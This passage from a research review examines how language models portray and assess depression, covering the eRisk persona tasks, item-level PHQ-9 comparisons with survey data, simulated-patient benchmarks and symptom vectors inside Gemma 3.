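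In the second check, two psychologists who had not helped design the personas talked to each one and rated it from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, such as fluency and the realism of its symptoms. The average rating was 3.92. Wang and colleagues conclude that clinicians reliably recognised the intended severity, but the psychologists rated how convincing the personas were, and only models estimated their BDI-II totals.

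### The eRisk conversation tasks

A pilot task at eRisk 2025, the competition that also ran the sentence-ranking task, used the personas. The teams' systems questioned the personas, which ran on GPT-4o and were told not to diagnose themselves. For each persona, a system had to submit a BDI-II total and up to four main symptoms. Parapar and colleagues report results for 13 runs from five teams.

In the 2026 task, the personas were 20 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and the rules forbade direct questions about depression. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (Gong and Guecha, 2026) describes the system that placed second of 21 teams and gives some of the official results. The table compares the run with the most accurate totals in each year to two ways of guessing.

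| | Average error in BDI-II total | Personas in the right band | Main symptoms identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best run, 2025 | 4.4 points | 58% | 29% |
| Best run, 2026 | 4.7 points | 55% | 30% |
| Answering 18 for every persona in 2025 | 10.7 points | 25% | – |
| Picking four of the 21 symptoms at random | – | – | 19% |

The errors come from a published score between 0 and 1, calculated by dividing the average error by 63 and subtracting the result from 1. This score makes weak results look strong. In 2025, a system that answered 18 for every persona, without any conversation, would have scored 0.83, and seven of the 13 runs scored no higher.

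The best systems clearly learned something about overall severity from the conversations. They did much worse at identifying each persona's symptoms, where they were not far above random guessing. Gong and Guecha say that identifying more than half of the main symptoms was difficult for every team in 2026. Their own run that best estimated total scores identified 19% of the main symptoms, the same as random guessing. A system can therefore get within five points of the correct total while misidentifying most of the symptoms.

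The share of personas in the right band also depends on where the bands begin. The 2025 task counted totals of 10 to 18 as mild, but the mild band on the BDI-II usually starts at 14. By that cutoff, two of the three "mild" personas, Gabriel (13) and Ethan (12), would be in the minimal band.

### Whose mistake is it?

A wrong score may come from the interviewer misjudging the conversation or from a poor portrayal of the persona. One of the 2026 personas had a true total of 6, in the minimal band, but Gong and Guecha's two systems, which used different models as interviewers, scored it 28 and 20. Both systems also overestimated the scores of four other personas.

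Gong and Guecha blame personas that deflected questions, but deflection should hide symptoms and lower the estimate. A simpler explanation is that some personas sounded more depressed than their scores implied, as models given a severity label usually do. Both systems also used GPT-5-nano for scoring, and it may have found symptoms too readily. Some personas were inconsistent too. One was asked in two separate sessions whether it had been harder on itself than usual, and it answered "I don't think I'm actually hard on myself" in the first and "definitely harder on myself" in the second.

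The quality of the simulated patients can strongly affect how good an interviewer seems. In a further test in *The Average Patient*, an automated interviewer placed about a quarter of the patients in the right severity band when they had been told only how severe their depression was, and about half when they had been given a real person's symptom profile.

### When models play both patient and rater

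*Large Language Models for Depression Assessment* describes a test in which models took both sides of a MADRS interview. The researchers wrote 139 patient profiles with known MADRS scores. Grok 4 and Claude 4.1 took turns as patient and clinician in some set-ups, while GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 played both parts in others. The clinician models' scores agreed well with those in the profiles (ICCs from 0.79 to 0.93).

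A high ICC suggests that models can act out and recognise degrees of depression, but it could also come from a habit that both sides share. Suppose a profile gives reduced sleep a 4, which on the MADRS means at least two hours lost, and the model playing the patient says, "I toss and turn a lot." A human clinician would ask how many hours were lost, and might settle on a 2. If the model playing the clinician also associates tossing and turning with a 4, it recovers the number in the profile, and the test counts their shared mistake as a success.

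The risk of criterion contamination is greatest when one model plays both the depressed person and the rater, because both roles draw on the same learned associations. Using two different models helps only somewhat, because they have probably learned from much of the same text about depression. A model's ratings of a patient played by a model therefore add little independent evidence about how either model would do with people.

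The test is better at finding disagreements. Grok overestimated 89% of the scores when it played the clinician, and most set-ups underestimated severe cases. When a profile had the highest score for suicidal thoughts, the clinician scored it at least two points too low 30% of the time. That would be a dangerous error in a clinic, but the test can't show whether the patient or the clinician made it. Safety training might have made the patient reluctant to express a strong wish to die, or the clinician reluctant to record one.

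Putting a person on one side of the interview helps to separate the two. Kebe and colleagues had models rate interviews with real patients. Bossio Botero, Yadav and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment*, where five experienced raters each interviewed four patients played by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that spoke through a synthetic voice, and scored them on the MADRS. The patients' preset totals ranged from 14 to 39.

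The raters agreed well (an ICC of 0.90), but their totals differed from the preset ones by an average of 5.8 points and were usually higher. The agreement among the five raters is good evidence that the patients came across as more depressed than intended. Bossio Botero and colleagues suggest that the model may have described symptoms too vividly or failed to distinguish neighbouring scores, but they do not rule out that the raters rounded up. The ICC is based on only four patients and could plausibly be as low as 0.68.

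The raters found the dialogue natural in 19 of the 20 interviews. A clinician can therefore find a simulated patient convincing and still score it almost six points away from the intended total. This means that realism ratings like those for TalkDep cannot confirm that a persona has its labeled severity.

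## Simulated patients compared with real ones, item by item

A simulated patient can have the intended total score and still have an unrealistic combination of symptoms. Suppose Anna and Ben fill in the PHQ-9. Anna answers "more than half the days" to all nine items and scores 9 × 2 = 18. Ben answers "nearly every day" to six items and "not at all" to the other three, and scores 6 × 3 = 18. Both scores are in the moderately severe band, but Ben might sleep, eat and concentrate normally while Anna has trouble with all three.

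Anna's and Ben's forms both total 18, so comparing only the totals would show no difference between them. Adding up the gaps between their answers on each item does show one. They are one point apart on six items and two points apart on three, so their distance is 6 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 12. The largest possible distance between two forms that both total 18 is 18.

### Comparing forms with the same total

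*The Average Patient* (November 2026) compares simulated and real forms at equal totals. This matters because the total limits the pattern. Only one form has a total of 27, and anyone who scores 24 must report at least eight symptoms, so very ill people look alike on the PHQ-9 whoever they are. The researchers used four main measures:

- the share of "not at all" answers, which shows how often patients lack a symptom
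- the share of forms that report every symptom
- diversity, the average distance between two randomly chosen forms with the same total, which is 0 if everyone with that total answers identically
- the correlation between items that remains after allowing for the total

The last measure shows which symptoms go together after accounting for overall severity. It takes the difference between a person's score on each item and the average score on that item among people with the same total, then correlates these differences for every pair of items. For example, if people with a total of 12 average 1.5 on the sleep item, someone with a total of 12 who scores 3 on sleep has a difference of 1.5. A rater that judged only overall severity would get these correlations wrong.

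Diversity alone would not reveal such an error. It is a sum over single items, so it depends only on how often people choose each answer on each item. A program could match people's diversity while combining symptoms in ways that patients rarely do.

### The average patient

Two forms from the same model can differ only because the prompts described different people or because the model chose its answers partly at random. If the prompts give little detail and the model nearly always picks the same answer, its forms must be nearly identical. The researchers call this limit on variation the information budget.

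We can write the budget in terms of entropy, H, which measures unpredictability in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among four equally likely answers has two.

H(form) ≤ I(prompt; form) + H(answer 1 | prompt) + … + H(answer 9 | prompt)

I(prompt; form) is the amount of information the form gives about the prompt. It can't exceed the information in the prompt, which is at most two bits if the prompt names one of four severities. The other terms are the randomness left in each answer once the prompt is fixed.

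That randomness was small, averaging 0.29 to 0.73 bits per item depending on the model, or about 2.6 to 6.6 bits over nine items. A model's forms for one severity were therefore at most about as varied as a choice among 6 to 97 equally likely forms, compared with roughly 1,300 to 12,500 for people with the same totals. These estimates are approximate because they come from only 50 forms per severity.

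The budget sets a limit on variety but doesn't predict which answers a model will give. For that the researchers propose the average-patient hypothesis, which is that a model answers each item at the level typical of the condition and severity in its prompt. In symbols, if ℓₖ(s) is the typical level of item k at severity s, then

P(answer to item k = ℓₖ(s)) ≥ 1 − ε for every item k

where ε is a small chance of giving some other answer. Every PHQ-9 item is a core symptom of depression, so one level can serve for all nine. The natural choice is 1 ("several days") for mild depression, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. The predicted totals are then 9 × 1 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18 and 9 × 3 = 27.

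The predicted score for moderate depression, 18, is well above the moderate band of 10 to 14, which may explain why models told that they are moderately depressed score too high. They may understand "moderate" well enough but apply it to every symptom, whereas a real person with moderate depression has some symptoms badly and others not at all.

The models' median totals of 17 for moderate depression and 25 for severe are close to these predictions. The median of 12 for mild depression is not, and only GPT-4.1 had the predicted median of 9. The hypothesis is a useful approximation, but it is too strict about single items. In the ten models whose answer probabilities the researchers could read, the most likely answer was the predicted level for 63% to 85% of items, compared with 48% to 56% for people with the same totals.

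### How the models' forms differed from people's

The researchers gave the 17 models eight questionnaires and compared their answers with nine sets of answers from real people. The largest set for the PHQ-9 came from NHANES, a national health survey, and covered 41,714 American adults. Another came from 2,359 older adults in rural China who were entering a depression trial. The other questionnaires covered anxiety, general distress, bodily symptoms, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders.

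The table shows the PHQ-9 results by severity band. The human figures come from NHANES respondents with the same total scores as the models' forms, and the model figures are medians.

| PHQ-9 total | Symptoms reported: people | Symptoms reported: models | "Not at all" answers: people | "Not at all" answers: models | Diversity: people | Diversity: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 43% | 27% | 7.6 | 1.1 |
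| 10–14 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 27% | 11% | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| 15–19 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 17% | 2% | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| 20–27 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 6% | 0% | 5.5 | 1.1 |

On forms with totals of 15 to 24, every model reported all of the first eight symptoms at least 99% of the time. Among real people with the same totals, 47% to 60% reported all eight, depending on which model's totals the researchers matched.

Across the questionnaires, models' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of people with the same total score. GPT-5.2, one of the newer models, varied least on the PHQ-9. A simple statistical classifier could also tell simulated forms from real ones, with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.86 on the PHQ-9 at totals of 15 to 24, compared with 0.56 for telling two real surveys apart. Giving each possible answer its own weight raised the AUC to between 0.97 and 0.99.

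Only 2.5% of the Chinese trial participants reported all nine symptoms, compared with 5.0% of NHANES respondents with the same totals. This is evidence against the idea that real patients have fuller sets of symptoms than respondents to a national survey, many of whom would never see a clinician.

On a questionnaire about bodily symptoms, the models reported fainting on 21% of forms, compared with 76% for people with the same total scores, but they reported most other symptoms more often than people did. So they were not simply agreeing with every item. They seem to have learned that fainting is unusual and to leave it out even when portraying patients ill enough to have it.

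The simulated patients also followed the usual order of symptoms too closely. With every model, they scored high on a rare symptom and low on a common one less often than real people did.

More surprisingly, the models overreported suicidal thoughts on the suicide item. At total scores of 15 to 24, they reported thoughts of death or self-harm on 60% to 100% of forms, compared with 43% of people. Models had avoided suicidal thoughts when Sakai and colleagues asked them to choose symptoms from a list, but here the form had a direct question about them and the prompt included a severity label.

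### Which symptoms go together

The leftover correlations test whether the models know which symptoms go together in patients who are equally ill. The researchers compared each group's 36 leftover correlations with those of all NHANES respondents, where a similarity of 1 would mean the same pattern. Samples of real people drawn to match the models' total scores had similarities of 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.13 to 0.61 for the models.

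Eleven of the 17 models still scored clearly above chance, so they had learned something about how symptoms combine. The researchers estimated chance by generating artificial forms that kept each model's answer frequencies at each total score but had no other links between items. These forms reached only −0.02 to 0.35.

Among real people with the same total score, those who slept worse than expected tended to be slightly more tired than expected (a correlation of 0.08). The correlation was lower in all 17 models, with a median of −0.03. The difference is small, but it agrees with the essay study, in which GPT-4 linked poor sleep to fatigue no more strongly than to appetite. Real people with poor concentration tended to have less low mood than others with the same total (−0.22), a pattern the models hardly reproduced (−0.04).

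When the researchers added random changes until the models' forms were as varied as people's, the similarity fell to between 0.01 and 0.12. A simulator's answers can therefore vary as much as people's but in different ways.

### People who fake an illness

For a model playing a patient, people who are also pretending are a fairer comparison than real patients. Clinical psychologists have long asked healthy people to fake a disorder to find out how their answers differ from patients'.

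The researchers used a public study in which university students filled in the PCL-5, a questionnaire with 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress, each scored from 0 to 4. In the study, 69 students had suffered a psychological or physical injury, and 46 were uninjured and answered honestly. Another 39 uninjured students were told to fake an injury to get a tuition discount. The 17 models played the same three roles.

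For each group, the researchers counted "not at all" answers and compared them with those of injured students who had the same totals. The fakers, who had no injury and were lying for money, gave this answer 0.90 times as often as the injured students (margin of error 0.75 to 1.03). The models, playing an honest injured student, gave it at most 0.37 times as often. The fakers' mix of present and absent symptoms was therefore more realistic than any model's.

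The instruction to fake also affected people and models differently. The students who faked did not have higher totals than the injured students, but 15 of the 17 models raised both their totals and their share of "extremely" answers when the role changed from an injured student to a faker. GPT-5.4 mini answered as an uninjured student instead of faking in 22 of 59 attempts.

This is a single study with few participants, and part of the comparison is fragile because the models' totals were mostly high and few injured students scored that high. When the researchers looked only at the range of totals typical of the fakers, the models still answered "not at all" at most 0.43 times as often as injured students. But when they measured the gap in percentage points instead of ratios, it was reliably larger than the fakers' gap for only one model. The classifier could not tell the fakers from the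 injured students (an AUC of 0.51) but could distinguish 16 of the 17 models from them. That test is also weak, because it had only 14 to 24 distinct injured students per model.

### Items and populations

Two other studies reached related conclusions by different methods. In *The Reliability Illusion in Synthetic Patients*, which *The Average Patient* summarises, Shen and Han (2026) gave four open models severity labels and had them answer the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety scale. The answers were highly consistent with one another, like those of Lin's model raters.

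Shen and Han then tested whether the items worked the same way in models and people. An item works differently in two groups if respondents with the same overall severity tend to score it differently depending on their group. Most PHQ-9 items worked differently in models and people, and the scores also failed a stricter statistical test of comparability. A total of 12 from a model therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a total of 12 from a person. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas* describes a similar problem on the CES-D, another depression questionnaire. Some items worked differently depending on the persona's gender, as they can in people, but the pattern didn't match the one found in people.

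Keough studied populations instead of severity levels. The prompts gave a person's race, gender, income and relationship status and asked for the statistically likely answers, without saying the person was depressed. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7, and the survey data came from NHANES.

Every group that Keough could compare with the survey scored too high on the PHQ-8, by 2.8 to 5.5 points on average. The main comparison left out transgender personas because the survey does not identify transgender people. Among the remaining personas, 18% scored 10 or more, compared with 7.5% of adults. None of these 14,400 forms scored in the severe range, although about one adult in 170 does. Of the forms, 55% scored between 5 and 9, compared with 15% of adults.

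In the real population, most people have few symptoms and a small minority have many. The models gave nearly every simulated person a moderate amount, so they underrepresented both the healthy and the very ill. The prompts had no severity label, so the excess of moderate cases cannot have resulted from the models misreading one.

The models also got differences between groups wrong. Low-income adults score about 2 points higher than high-income adults, but the gap was 4.8 points in the simulation. Black adults score 0.33 points higher than white adults on average, but this difference disappeared in the simulation.

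Some of the excess may come from the choice of comparison group. Most of the survey data were from 2005 to 2018, and depression scores have risen since. With data from 2021 to 2023, the excess shrank by about a point but remained in every group. The prompt also described a screening, and people who attend screenings tend to score higher than the general public. Keough estimates that about half of the overall excess would remain in a comparison with ordinary primary care patients.

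Simulated patients can be too similar to one another and still have unstable scores. When Keough ran the same prompt twice, the two totals differed by less than 2 points on average, but they fell in different severity bands about a third of the time. Many totals were just below 10, a threshold clinicians commonly use in deciding whether to start treatment, so a small change often moved a patient over it.

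### Recovering within a few replies

Forms can't show how a simulated patient behaves during a conversation. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated conversations with conversations between people, using seven models in two simulation frameworks. PATIENT-Ψ builds a patient from a map of beliefs, emotions and behaviours of the kind cognitive behavioural therapists use, and Roleplay-doh turns experts' feedback into written rules for the patient to follow. For each human conversation, the simulator received a profile of the patient and held a new conversation of up to 16 turns, with the model gpt-oss-20b as the counsellor.

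The simulated patients improved much too fast. Another model labelled each reply according to whether the patient was stuck in a problem, beginning to reflect on it, or showing a change in feeling or thinking. Over 40% of the human patients remained stuck throughout the first 16 turns, while the simulated ones began to get past this stage by about the third. The simulated patients' mood was mostly negative at first, but positive replies rose rapidly by about the fourth turn. Human patients' mood changed more slowly, and at any point 30% to 50% of their replies were neutral.

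The simulated patients also spoke too much and too uniformly. Their replies averaged 64 to 319 words, depending on the set-up, compared with 18 for people. They all used a wide vocabulary, with much less variation between them than between people.

A simulated patient who becomes hopeful after a few kind replies may be portraying milder sadness than its profile describes. Under the MADRS anchors, a patient who is low but brightens up without difficulty scores only 2 out of 6 for reported sadness. The quick change in mood is therefore a failure to portray the symptom as well as a stylistic flaw. The same kind of model that reports every symptom on a form can be too easily cheered up in conversation.

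Hoang and colleagues used crowd-sourced and acted dialogues for the human conversations because privacy rules make recordings of real therapy hard to obtain. The results therefore show how models differ from the people in these dialogues, some of whom were acting, and real patients might differ from both. The counsellor could also have caused some of the rapid recovery by pushing for solutions, though the main findings held when a second model played the counsellor.

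As a partial check, twenty mental health professionals read pairs of simulated conversations and chose the one closer to how a real patient would talk. Their majority choice agreed with the benchmark's ranking 92% of the time. That is encouraging, but each pair came from simulators at least four places apart in a ranking of 14, and the professionals agreed only moderately with one another.

Larger models were not reliably better. PATIENT-Ψ running on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models tested, got the best score, and gpt-oss-20b did better than gpt-oss-120b in both frameworks. Hoang and colleagues suspect that more capable models sound too coherent and self-aware for a depressed patient.

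### Testing an interviewer on uniform patients

Uniform patients are a poor test of a system that assesses patients. *The Average Patient* presents such a system, which asked each simulated patient about the nine PHQ-9 symptoms. A model then scored the transcript.

Some of the simulated patients received only a severity level, and the system marked at most 0.3% of their first eight symptoms as absent. A system that reported every symptom in every patient would have done just as well on them, so they could not show whether the system recognised absent symptoms. Other patients received a real person's PHQ-9 answers from NHANES as private background, and they lacked 18.8% of the symptoms. For these patients, always answering "present" would have been right 81% of the time, while the system was right 96% to 98% of the time.

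These results also explain why the system had placed only about a quarter of the label-only patients in the right severity band. There were four bands, and almost every patient below "severe" scored too high, so nearly all the correct placements were severe patients. Five graduate students had the same difficulty when they read 64 of the transcripts without knowing which prompt each patient had. On average, they placed 35% of the label-only patients in the right band, compared with 56% of those with a real profile.

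The simulated patients still exaggerated some symptoms when the models were given a real profile. When the profile listed a symptom as occurring on "several days", the students rated it higher 75% of the time, so some of the exaggeration came from how the models described the symptoms.

A program can also learn the wrong patterns from simulated patients. The researchers trained a program to predict, from a person's answers to the other eight items, whether they had reported thoughts of death or self-harm. The table compares its predictions with real people's answers.

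| Total on items 1–8 | People who reported such thoughts | Prediction after training on simulated patients | Prediction after training on real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 6% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 10–14 | 18% | 14% | 14% |
| 15–19 | 39% | 73% | 40% |
| 20–24 | 58% | 99% | 69% |

The program trained on simulated patients would miss nearly everyone at risk with mild symptoms. It still ranked people about as well as programs trained on equally small random samples of real people. Its unadjusted probabilities would be badly misleading, but the researchers could correct most of the error by adjusting them with data from 1,000 real respondents.

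### Is the prompt to blame?

A model told only that it is "a person living with moderate depression" has no details about the person it should portray. If one clinician filled in 50 forms for "a moderately depressed person", those forms would probably look alike too, but that wouldn't show that the clinician thinks all patients are the same. The students who faked an injury were 39 people with different experiences to draw on, whereas a single model filled in all of the simulated patients' forms.

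This objection is strong against the diversity results. Keough accepts a version of it and does not claim that the models vary too little, because repeating one fixed description 30 times is not a request for 30 different people. An earlier version of Keough's paper included a result of that kind, but Keough withdrew it. The information budget also implies that prompts with almost no information will produce similar patients unless the model's answers are very random.

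The flat pattern of symptoms is harder to defend, because even one moderately depressed person would usually lack a few symptoms. The models may be making the best guess for each item separately. Most people with a total of 12 have most of the symptoms, so "present" is usually the safest guess for each, although few people have them all. This is a sensible way to predict single answers, but the task was to predict how one person would answer the whole form. A model that accurately estimates how common each symptom is can therefore still portray a patient whom clinicians seldom meet.

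If the objection is right, giving the models an individual to portray should remove the problem. The table shows the results of changing the prompt. Diversity is a percentage of the diversity among real people with the same total scores, and the figures for models are medians of seven models.

| What the prompt contained | Diversity | "Not at all" answers on items 1–8, totals 15–24 | Totals in the intended band |
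|---|---|---|---|
| A severity label | 16% | 0.0% | 39% |
| The label and a statement that people differ | 29% | 0.1% | 48% |
| The label and a short biography | 23% | 0.0% | 47% |
| A target total in place of the label | 35% | 0.2% | 68% |
| Five real forms from the intended band | 48% | 0.5% | 83% |
| TalkDep's 12 personas | 41% | 0.0% | – |
| Intake forms of 400 counselling clients | 39% | 1.1% | – |
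| Real people | 100% | 9.9% | – |

The most informative change was telling the models that people differ, specifically that most people with the same level of depression have some of the problems "not at all", and asking them to "Answer as one specific person, not as an average." Their answers became somewhat more varied, but even with this information, six of the seven models almost never chose "not at all" at the higher totals. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 6.5%.

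The intake forms, from the counselling simulator CACTUS, described 400 different people in enough detail for every client to answer differently. Each of the 17 models filled in the PHQ-9 once for each client, but only 43% to 68% of a model's answer patterns were distinct, compared with 97% to 98% for real people with the same totals. In PSI-Bench, too, each simulator received a profile of a particular person, and the simulated patients were still more alike than the people they were based on.

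More reasoning helped models reach the intended PHQ-9 totals but did not improve the pattern of symptoms. GPT-5 mini placed 52% of its totals in the intended band with little or no reasoning and 98% or 99% with more, presumably because it could work out which answers added up to a suitable total. Even then, it reported all nine symptoms on about nine in ten forms with totals of 15 to 24. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.5 also hit the band much more often with more reasoning, but their answers showed the same lack of variety. This is pure matching, since the models satisfied the scoring rule more often without learning anything new about depression.

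Larger models' answers did not reliably vary more than those of smaller models from the same family, and none of the 52 combinations of model and prompt exceeded 57% of human diversity. The 17 models tested did not include today's strongest, and the only Claude model was Haiku 4.5. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) covers 37 models released up to mid-2026 and describes the same over-consistent, low-variance answers on Lithuanian questionnaires about work. On several measures, a statistical program without a language model came closer to the human answers than any of the models. The questionnaires were not clinical, but the results suggest that the problem is general and persists in newer models.

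The best evidence for the objection comes from the simulated patients that were given a real person's answers. Their interviews recovered half to two thirds of the variety in the profiles, and the scores correlated with the given answers at 0.70 to 0.83, item by item. So the models can portray an unusual patient when someone specifies the symptoms. But the real person's answers had already supplied the hardest part, which symptoms belong together in one person, and the models only had to put them into words.

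Some researchers are trying to give models more detail about each patient without giving them the answers. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic or Authentic?*, argue that most simulators rely on prompts that describe a patient at a single point in time, and instead build patients from people's social media histories over time. In *Developing Virtual Personas from User-Level Social Media Data* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly filled in the PHQ-9 for personas built from the histories of Italian Reddit users.

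The simulated patients' answers were so similar partly because the prompts gave little detail, but also because the models made poor use of the individual detail they received. Neither cause is good evidence that the models don't know the symptoms, because they ranked common and rare ones partly as people do and described a given profile fairly well. They failed most clearly at answering as one particular person with depression. A human comparison is still missing. If clinicians filled in the PHQ-9 for the same 400 counselling clients and their answers were equally repetitive, the intake forms would be the main cause.

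## How symptoms are represented inside a model

A language model can reach the same score in several ways, so researchers have begun to examine what happens inside the model between reading a complaint and scoring it.

### Layers, activations and directions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, each of which adjusts every list based on the tokens before it. The numbers at a given layer are called the model's activations. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers, and each of its lists has 5,376 numbers.

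One can treat such a list of activations as a point in a space of 5,376 dimensions, where texts that the model processes in similar ways lie close together. A direction in this space can represent a concept. To find one for sadness, researchers might subtract the average activations for cheerful sentences from the average for sad ones. They can then measure how far a new sentence lies in that direction. They can also shift the activations in that direction while the model runs, which is called steering, and see whether the output changes.

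### Three groups of symptoms in Gemma 3

In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of depressive symptoms in the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They chose the version without instruction training because they thought safety training might distort how the model represents symptoms. (This is a different team from the Zhu and colleagues who studied spoken interviews.)

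The study started with 51 short symptom descriptions from the DSM-5, the ICD-10, the HAM-D, the MADRS, the PHQ-9 and PROCEED, a set of outcomes that patients consider important. Two psychiatrists sorted the descriptions into three groups. The mood group (19 descriptions) also included loss of interest, guilt and poor concentration. The somatic group (24) covered sleep, appetite, fatigue and slowed or agitated movement. The suicidality group had 8.

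In a pilot run, the activations for the PROCEED descriptions were separate from all the others, whatever the symptom, because PROCEED is written as bullet points. Activations evidently reflect style as well as meaning, so Zhu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 rewrite every description as plain prose about a third person to reduce this effect.

Zhu and colleagues then recorded the activations at the input and after each layer, and calculated the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them. Of the eight distance measures they tried, three separated the groups most clearly at layer 21, where the highest ratio was 6.91. The choice of layer is not clear-cut, since two other measures reached 6.35 and 6.37 at layers 36 and 40. They preferred layer 21 because part of the difference at the later layers may have come from how widely each group was scattered.

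### From 5,376 numbers to three

At layer 21, the researchers averaged the activations for each group to get three symptom vectors. To score a new passage x, they calculated

β(x) = G⁺ V c(x), where G = V Vᵀ

Here c(x) is the passage's average activation, the rows of V are the three symptom vectors, and β(x) contains the scores for mood, somatic symptoms and suicidality. The product V c(x) measures how well the passage lines up with each vector. G measures how much the vectors overlap, and its pseudoinverse, G⁺, corrects for that overlap. The resulting scores are the weights that bring a mixture of the three vectors closest to c(x).

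Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the mood vector was (10, 1) and the somatic vector (10, −1). All the texts share the 10. A passage at (10, 1) should count as purely about mood, but without the correction it scores 10 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 101 for mood and 99 for somatic symptoms. With the correction, it scores 1 for mood and 0 for somatic symptoms.

However, the corrected scores are sensitive to small changes. If the passage moves slightly, to (10, 2), its corrected scores become 1.5 and −0.5. The scores add up to 1 in both cases because the mixture has to reproduce the shared first coordinate, 10, so a higher mood score means a lower somatic one.

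The condition number measures this sensitivity. It is 1 for vectors of equal length at right angles, 100 in the example, and 14,611.6 for the real symptom vectors. Two vectors of equal length with a condition number that high would be about one degree apart. Zhu and colleagues used the pseudoinverse to keep the calculation stable, but as they define it, the pseudoinverse equals the ordinary inverse whenever one exists, so it doesn't by itself remove the sensitivity.

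The vectors for different symptoms are nearly the same. The researchers think this is because descriptions of one symptom often mention others. But part of the similarity probably arises because the vectors are plain averages, which include whatever the model's activations have in common for any English prose about a person. Subtracting the average activation for neutral text would remove that part. The similarity is therefore not good evidence that the model confuses the symptoms.

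### How the vectors did on unseen passages

The test used 423 new passages, 141 per group, from William Styron's memoir *Darkness Visible*, the *Handbook of Depression* and the Reddit posts of ReDSM5. Claude rewrote these in the third person too. The table gives the median scores.

| Passages about | Mood score | Somatic score | Suicidality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
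| Somatic symptoms | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Suicidality | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

Down each column, the matching group scored highest. Vectors built from 51 textbook-like descriptions therefore carried some information over to quite different writing.

The scores can be used to rank passages on one axis, but not to tell which symptom a single passage describes. The typical mood passage scored −0.08 for mood and 0.85 for suicidality, and the typical somatic passage also scored higher for suicidality than for somatic symptoms. Labelling each passage by its highest score would probably mark most of them as suicidal.

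The scores describe a passage's position relative to the three groups, not how much of each symptom it contains, so a negative mood score does not mean that the mood was good. The medians in each row add up to almost exactly 1, as in the small example, so a passage that scores high on one axis must score low elsewhere.

The sources of the passages are another problem. All 141 mood passages came from the two books, while 62% of the somatic passages and 75% of the suicidality passages came from Reddit. The groups' scores on the mood axis fall as their Reddit share rises, so the mood vector may partly be detecting bookish prose. Rewriting the passages could have reduced this effect if it had made more than surface edits. The somatic result is less likely to come from the difference in sources, because the somatic group scored highest on its axis even though its Reddit share was between the other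 two.

The passages also test whether a model recognizes a text's topic more than whether it can tell if someone has the symptom. For example, one textbook sentence is a general statement that people with depression have cognitive deficits. A fairer test would include passages in which someone denies a symptom or describes someone else's. Models in the EviDial study often got such passages wrong.

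### Telling depressive text from happy text

Symptom scores mean little for a text that isn't about depression, so Zhu and colleagues built a separate check for whether a text is depressive. They averaged the three symptom vectors and subtracted the average activation for nine cheerful or hopeful excerpts, whose sources ranged from classical Chinese poetry to the US Constitution. They then measured how closely this depression vector matched the 423 depressive passages and 423 crowdsourced descriptions of happy moments.

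The AUC was 0.789, so a depressive passage outscored a happy one about four times in five. This is modest for a distinction most readers would find easy. The median scores were 0.229 for depressive passages and 0.218 for happy ones, the two sets of scores overlapped heavily, and Zhu and colleagues describe the vector as unreliable for single passages. The happy passage with the highest depression score was about a sore throat clearing up, which suggests that the vector responds partly to talk of illness. The second highest was about going shopping, which is harder to explain.

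Even a clearer separation would not have shown that the vector represents depression. Happy moments differ from depressive passages in mood, subject and vocabulary, and a vector that detected any kind of misery would separate the two sets equally well.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model, merged nine symptoms into three groups for lack of data, and did not check the scores against diagnoses or treatment outcomes. Their results support the narrow conclusion that Gemma 3's activations carry some information about which group of symptoms a passage concerns.

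### How much the words alone can do

That information may come from vocabulary. Passages about sleep and appetite use different words from passages about guilt, so almost any system that represents words would separate them to some degree.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much this explanation accounts for in four published cases, including pain and emotion, by replacing the language model's activations with static word vectors. Each word has one fixed list of numbers, which reflects the words it tends to appear near. A sentence is represented by the average of its words' lists, so word order and context have no effect.

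These averages separated descriptions of pain from matched control sentences with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. They also distinguished twelve emotions, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, in stories whose writer was told not to name the emotion. A story about grief can leave out the word "grief" and still share other words with stories about grief.

Barenholtz's lesson also applies to the symptom vectors, although the study did not test depression. Zhu and colleagues adapted their projection method from work on static word vectors, where a word's position on a line from "small" to "big" reflects how large people think the thing is. Until someone runs the 423 passages through static vectors, nobody can tell how much of the result depends on Gemma's ability to read a sentence in context. Language models did better than word averages in Barenholtz's comparisons,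 sometimes by a lot, so Gemma may well do better here too.

### Changing the internal state

Even information that only a large model could extract may not affect its answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect suicidal thoughts, lists this as a limitation of its own separation measures. The direct test is to change the activation while keeping the text the same and see whether the answer changes.

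Onysk and Huys (2025), in *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition*, ran such a test on depression scores. They asked 704 people eight open questions based on the first eight PHQ-9 items, such as how they had been sleeping, and required at least 30 words per answer. The participants then filled in the PHQ-9, the SDS and the GAD-7.

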